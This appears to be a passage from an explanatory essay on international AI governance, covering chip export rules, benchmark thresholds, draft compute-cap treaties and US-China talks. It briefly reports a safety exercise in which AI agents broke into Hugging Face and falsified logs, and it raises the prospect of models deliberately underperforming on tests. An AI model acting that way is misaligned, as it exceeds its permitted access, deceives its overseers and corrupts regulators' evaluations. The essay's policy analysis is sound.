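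| January 2026 | Case-by-case approval for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory speeds below 6,500 gigabytes a second | Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, with a memory speed of 4,800 |

Nvidia announced the A800 within about a month of the first rule, and the government took almost a year to close the gap. The H800 calculated as fast as the restricted H100 and differed mainly in how quickly it shared data with other chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The H20 was much slower at calculation, but its memory was faster than the H100's, which helps when running a language model. The second rule limited calculation speed, which matters most for training, but not memory speed. The laws on training compute similarly cover training and leave out use.

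The 2023 and 2025 revisions came 12 and 18 months after the previous rules, and one government could make them without anyone else's consent. The 2026 change followed President Trump's decision to allow H200 sales in return for a quarter of the revenue. Unlike the earlier revisions, it was not a response to a new chip that had exposed a gap in the wording. The new rule made it possible to approve chips with more than four times the score that had triggered the first restrictions.

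### Would capability tests age better?

A law could set its threshold by what a model can do. Efficiency gains would not weaken such a rule, because it would cover a capable model however little computation its training took. Article 51 of the EU AI Act already lets the Commission judge models by benchmarks and add new ones.

But thresholds based on test scores also go out of date. ARC-AGI-1, published in 2019, is a set of visual puzzles that most people find fairly easy. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored zero in 2020 and its GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 75.7 per cent. If a regulator had set a threshold of 50 per cent in the middle of that year, a model would have passed it within about six months.

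A rule that is triggered quickly is still working if its test measures something dangerous. But puzzle scores are weak evidence of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and the test no longer separates models once most of them pass. Results also depend on how testers run the model. The o3 model scored 75.7 per cent within the foundation's spending limit, and 87.5 per cent when it used about 170 times as much computation on the same puzzles. It would have crossed an 80 per cent trigger only in the second run.

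Combining many tests into a single scale, as Ho, Denain and colleagues did, would make the measure last longer. But a model with an ordinary average could still be unusually good at the skill that worries a regulator. The same researchers found that Anthropic's Claude models did better at coding than their overall scores predicted and worse on a test involving images.

Developers normally want high test scores, and Epoch AI warns that some models do better on benchmarks than in real use because developers train for the benchmarks. If a high score brought restrictions, a developer would have a reason to make a model underperform during the test. Examiners could respond with secret questions and their own attempts to draw out the model's abilities, but they would need access that a rival government might refuse.

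The timing is harder to fix, because examiners can test a model only after someone has at least partly trained it. That may be early enough for a rule about public releases, but it is too late for a treaty meant to prevent a dangerous model from existing. As Barnett points out, other states could hardly verify that the model's owner had deleted every copy.

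## What can an AI treaty take from this record?

Most of the treaties in this history restrained governments that owned or wanted a weapon, whereas a treaty on frontier AI would mainly restrain private companies. These companies build general-purpose systems for civilian customers and improve them between rounds of talks. Researchers have drafted such treaties anyway, borrowing freely from the naval, nuclear and chemical agreements. Their drafts fix some of the weaknesses of those agreements and repeat a few others.

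### How AI differs from earlier weapons

Fujimoto and Benz, following Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison, name three differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while competing companies lead AI development. Nuclear weapons need large physical plants, while AI is digital. Nuclear weapons also changed over decades, which gave diplomats time to negotiate, while AI may have changed before talks end.

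The pace of AI development makes the lag worse, and so does the range of uses. The same model can write advertisements, find flaws in software or help to design its successor, so drafters have no single-purpose object to describe, as they did with gas shells. Models can also be copied, so nobody can recall one after its developer has published it, whereas scrapping a battleship removed it for good.

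The Hague rules governed what armies did in war, but an AI system can also do harm earlier, while its developer is still testing it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes how, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. No government had ordered an attack, so a rule about use in war would not have applied. Fear of retaliation, which restrained the use of gas in the Second World War, does little to prevent an accident.

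AI's hardware makes it easier to control. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, note that Nvidia designs most AI chips and that TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find any data centre with 10,000 or more top-end chips, though clusters of fewer than 100 might be very hard to detect. This advantage may not last, because China is building its own supply chain and better methods reduce the number of chips a dangerous project would need.

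### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Many proposals for governing AI are modeled on nuclear arms control, often as an "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. They add that software is harder to detect than uranium, and that governments have had no shared shock like Hiroshima to make them agree about the danger.

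Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can be useful without a close match. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, makes radical proposals easier to discuss, and provides warnings. The Baruch Plan of 1946, for example, would have given an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. According to one of the studies Hatz reviewed, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other. The philosopher Toby Ord warns that if even the Manhattan Project could not keep its ideas from Soviet spies, an AI company should not count on a long secret lead in which to make its systems safe.

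This defence is reasonable but sets a low bar. If nuclear policies count as lessons whether or not they would work for AI, nothing could show that the analogy is unhelpful. Hatz also included only works that drew lessons from the nuclear case, so the review cannot show how many scholars studied that case and found nothing useful. And a literature built on nuclear weapons leaves out gas, mines and submarines, where the record is worse, so it probably makes an AI treaty look more achievable than the wider history does.

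The comparison between chips and uranium has been the most useful one for people drafting treaties. Both are physical, scarce and necessary, so a treaty can control them even when it cannot control knowledge. But chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and publishing a trained model, which lets other people skip the expensive step of training, has no nuclear equivalent.

### Capping the computation used in training

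*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt at a full treaty text and borrowed principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The most detailed later draft is by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They want a halt, possibly lasting decades, to progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

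The draft treaty bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For models that existed before the treaty, it bans further training above 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published many of them. The draft lets those models stay in use because nobody could take them back. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and the developer may use only methods from an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP have no oversight. The paper describes these numbers as guesses.

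Their procedure for updating the limits is much quicker than any in the older treaties. The head of a technical body could change a limit at once if delay would be dangerous. The change would lapse after thirty days unless an Executive Council approved it, and that council would at first consist of only the United States and China, each with a veto. Published estimates of algorithmic efficiency imply that the computation needed for a given capability falls by between 9 and 29 per cent a month, so a thirty-day lag would hardly matter. A longer delay would follow if either government preferred the old limit and vetoed the change.

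The same two governments could amend the treaty itself, with changes taking effect as soon as they agreed. Other parties could make suggestions but would have no vote. This would prevent two versions of the treaty from being in force at once, which can happen under ordinary treaty law. But more than a hundred states would have to sign a text that two others could rewrite, and the Soviet Union objected to a similar feature of the Baruch Plan.

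Verification under the draft depends on finding the chips. Within 120 days, each party would have to register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and move it to a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, and they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Inspectors would also have to distinguish training from running finished models, since the same chips can do both. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could prevent a cluster from being used for training.

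These inspections have two weak points. A surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the agreement of the whole Executive Council, so China or the United States could block a search on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a suspected state no such veto. The draft also allows lighter checks at sensitive sites such as military data centres, where a government would most likely hide a forbidden project. These concessions make it easier for the two governments to sign, but they weaken the treaty against the parties best able to break it.

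### Banning dangerous capabilities

Some researchers would rather set "red lines", which forbid particular abilities or acts regardless of how much computation is involved. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives as examples systems that can copy themselves without help, carry out cyberattacks at a certain level, or do a large share of today's intellectual work. Better training methods would not weaken such a rule, and in principle it would never need relaxing.

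Finke nonetheless prefers a limit that inspectors can measure, because nobody has found a way to define capability limits that a determined developer could not evade. Governments would also disagree about which abilities are too valuable to ban. Scher and colleagues say they too would prefer to limit capability, but that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

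A model can also cross a red line after it has passed its tests. Scher and colleagues warn that a new way of writing instructions could make an old model far better at some critical task. The developer would be in breach without having changed the model, and anyone who had downloaded a copy would have the forbidden ability too. Examiners would have to retest old models whenever someone found a better technique.

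Red lines about conduct are easier to write. As an early step, Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or election systems. They present this as building on a 2024 understanding between the two governments that limited AI's control over nuclear weapons. Such a promise holds up well as technology changes because it is defined by the targets of an attack rather than the tool used. But the victim of a cyberattack may not know who launched it or whether AI was involved, and the promise doesn't cover accidents during development.

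### Restricting AI research

A cap on computation leaves researchers free to get more capability from the same amount. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, the low end of current estimates. To keep the same control, the minimum size of a monitored cluster would have to fall at the same rate. A minimum of 16 chips would drop below a single chip after three years. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible.

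Their draft therefore also restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose models, methods for training across scattered sites, and improvements in AI chips. Research for a specific application, such as diagnosing disease, stays unrestricted as long as it does not make AI in general more capable. This boundary would be hard to draw, since a technique that trains a medical model more cheaply may do the same for a language model. The technical body could move the boundary as quickly as it could change the compute limits.

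To check compliance, the American and Chinese governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The paper argues that this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. It cites a centre founded in 1994 that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so they had less reason to sell their skills.

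In this respect the draft resembles the biological weapons treaty more than the nuclear ones, which is discouraging. A few people with ordinary equipment can do the forbidden work, and a permitted project gives them good cover. The paper concedes that an effort to develop a different kind of AI might involve only a few researchers and common hardware.

AI systems that do research themselves would make this harder. Counting researchers is a poor way to measure how much research is going on if a company can run thousands of copies of a capable model. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress before that point, partly because inspectors can check whether someone is training a new model much more easily than they can check what an existing one is working on. In August 2025 they thought it was not obvious that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. That judgement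 is probably out of date, because models have improved a great deal since then. A ban on automated AI research would now require inspectors to see what a company asks its own models to do, which would expose nearly all its commercial secrets.

### Deciding when the limits end

Governments would be more willing to accept a limit if they knew how it might end. Finke examined the exit clauses of earlier weapons and environmental treaties and found that none set out conditions under which the treaty would have achieved its purpose and could end. The clauses mostly dealt with states that wanted to leave early.

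It is hard to find a condition for lifting the limits that is both accurate and easy to check, and none of the conditions that Finke rated scored high on both. A fixed date is easy to check but does not depend on whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research would be a more accurate guide, but experts would argue about whether it had gone far enough. The number of AI accidents might be a compromise, but anyone who wanted the limits to continue could cause an accident. Companies that wanted the limits lifted would also work hard to meet any condition on paper.

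Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, which would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A party could also withdraw on four months' notice after an extraordinary event. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the treaty started building one, the parties could leave in time to stay ahead.

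This design seems fragile, because a government could end the treaty just by rejecting every proposed condition and refusing an extension. The balloon ban of 1899 also lapsed on a fixed date, just as air attacks were becoming practical. Finke's limit also can only go up. If the computation needed for a dangerous capability fell threefold a year, it would fall 243-fold in five years, so a cap with no ban on research would have lost most of its effect before the parties met to consider relaxing it. Finke recognises that such a cap would not stop progress.

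The MIRI draft, at the other extreme, has no end date. A party that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and, during that year, hand over or disable all its large chip clusters. After leaving, it could still face military action if it tried to build a superintelligence. Given these terms, a government may decide that it is safer never to join.

### Redrafting a compute cap

The simplest compute cap would be a single sentence, such as "No party may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP." A treaty could instead follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, which combines a broad ban on a purpose with a separate list for inspectors. An illustrative redraft could have four parts.

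- *The ban.* No party may train, modify or run an AI system, by any method, in order to create a superintelligence or to automate the research that would lead to one.
- *The permitted purposes.* Anyone who trains a general-purpose model or connects a large number of AI chips needs a permitted purpose, such as medicine or translation. The method and the amount of computation must fit that purpose.
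- *The annex.* This sets the figures above which parties must declare their work and admit inspectors. Training above 10^24 FLOP counts as forbidden unless the developer can show a permitted purpose. The annex does not limit the ban.
- *The standing body.* A technical body can tighten the annex on thirty days' notice unless two-thirds of the parties object. Loosening it takes unanimous consent.

The table applies the simple cap and the redraft to five invented projects.

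| Project | Simple cap | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| A weather model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden | Lawful once the developer shows its purpose |
| A model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP by a new method, as capable as one that used to take 10^25 | Lawful | Depends on its purpose, and the body can lower the figure within weeks |
| An older model given 5 × 10^22 FLOP of extra training so that it can do AI research | Lawful | Forbidden |
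| A thousand copies of an existing model, set to work on better training methods | Lawful, since nobody is training a model | Forbidden |
| A general assistant for office work, trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP | Lawful | Disputed |

The redraft covers the projects in the middle of the table, which a simple cap misses. As with the chemical ban, a government caught using an unforeseen method could deny the facts but could not claim that the treaty allowed it.

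A chemical weapon and a pesticide have different purposes, but a company selling a general assistant, like the office assistant, and a company trying to build a superintelligence both want their system to be as capable as possible. Nor is there a set amount of computation that a good assistant needs, since more nearly always makes it better. The quantity test that makes the chemical ban workable would therefore give inspectors little help with the models that matter most, though it would work much better for narrow systems such as the weather model.

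Governments would also lose the certainty of a single number. Inspectors can compare a cap with the chips and electricity at a site, but they would have to infer a project's purpose from documents and interviews. A body that could tighten the limits over a powerful minority's objections could shut down a multibillion-dollar project with a month's notice. The United States and China would almost certainly insist on a veto, which the MIRI draft allows, and the annex would then keep up with technology only while both countries agreed.

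The MIRI draft already contains part of this design. Its first article forbids creating superintelligence "by any means". It defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability nobody could safely test for. To avoid having to prove intent, the draft presumes that any unauthorised work above the limits aims to create superintelligence. This is sensible for large projects, but training below 10^22 FLOP would face neither the presumption nor inspections, so the ban would mostly go unenforced there.

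### Acting early, waiting or having no treaty

The case for an early treaty, even a flawed one, is that AI would be harder to control later. Scher and colleagues argue that once a dangerous model exists, governments must control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains one. Chips will spread, and governments that come to see AI as decisive may build secret data centres that they do not have today. Nobody knows how much computation is too much, so Scher and colleagues would rather set the limit too low than too high. Lena Trabucco's essay for the Hoover Institution similarly warns against waiting for the first catastrophe to create the political will for rules on military AI. An early rule can also give later negotiators something to build on, as the ban on exploding bullets did.

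Fujimoto and Benz are less sure, because governments are still working out what they want from AI. They write that the time for arms control "may not be now" and suggest confidence-building measures, which reduce the risk of misunderstanding through openness instead of limits. According to one of the studies Hatz reviewed, a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like. Waiting would also give drafters a better idea of what to restrict, as Captain Mahan wanted in 1899.

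Finke describes a middle course that states took to protect the ozone layer. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, they promised to study the problem without committing to cuts, and binding limits followed in the Montreal Protocol. That worked because the ozone layer was thinning slowly. AI is developing much faster, so Finke would impose limits first and then let the parties study the conditions for lifting them.

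Waiting makes most sense if governments use the time to map where the chips are, develop ways to check what chips are doing, and practise inspections. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure monitoring devices built into chips would take two to five years to develop, and they know of no significant progress since the estimate appeared in 2024. If nobody does this work, a treaty will be no easier to verify in five years than it is now, and AI will be more advanced.

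Other people oppose any treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that theirs would give up useful technology, surrender the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create surveillance powers that a government could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligence built with current methods could kill everyone, and argue that even a 10 per cent chance of this would justify a halt. Readers who think the chance is tiny will find these sacrifices absurd. Trabucco adds a historical reason for doubt, which is that attempts to ban a military technology have usually collapsed once it became central to military power.

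The draft also creates a danger of mistaken attacks. A party with credible evidence that someone was trying to build a superintelligence could sabotage or bomb the data centre as a last resort. The other parties would agree not to retaliate, and the council would review the attack afterwards. Evidence about what happens inside a data centre is often ambiguous, and the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, so a mistaken attack could do more harm than many of the projects the treaty is meant to stop.

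This danger might exist even without a treaty. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rival states deter one another from seizing AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that tries. Each government would need to know what the others were doing in their data centres, just as it would under a treaty, but would have to rely on spies and satellites alone. Mistakes would probably be more common than with inspectors on the spot. The objections therefore seem strongest against the full MIRI draft, with its bans on research and its right to attack, and are much weaker against a modest agreement to give notice of very large training runs.

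### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China, the two governments whose consent matters most, have agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the statements they issued after President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using a term President Trump prefers, while the Chinese text refers to AI.

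According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House did not say when the US-China communication channel for AI incidents would open, which incidents would count or what each side would disclose. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy interviewed by VOA, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gained unauthorised access to computers in either country. He added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed by VOA, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

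The United States and China were still establishing the channel in November, according to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, whom the Russian state news agency Sputnik quotes in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The two governments had promised another round of talks by the end of that month, but it is unclear whether it has taken place.

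These steps match the early stages that Scher and colleagues imagined leading to their treaty, in which the two governments would set up secure channels and share information before accepting any limits. They are also the kind of confidence-building measures that Fujimoto and Benz recommend. But they may not lead any further. Chris McGuire, a former official at the National Security Council, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.
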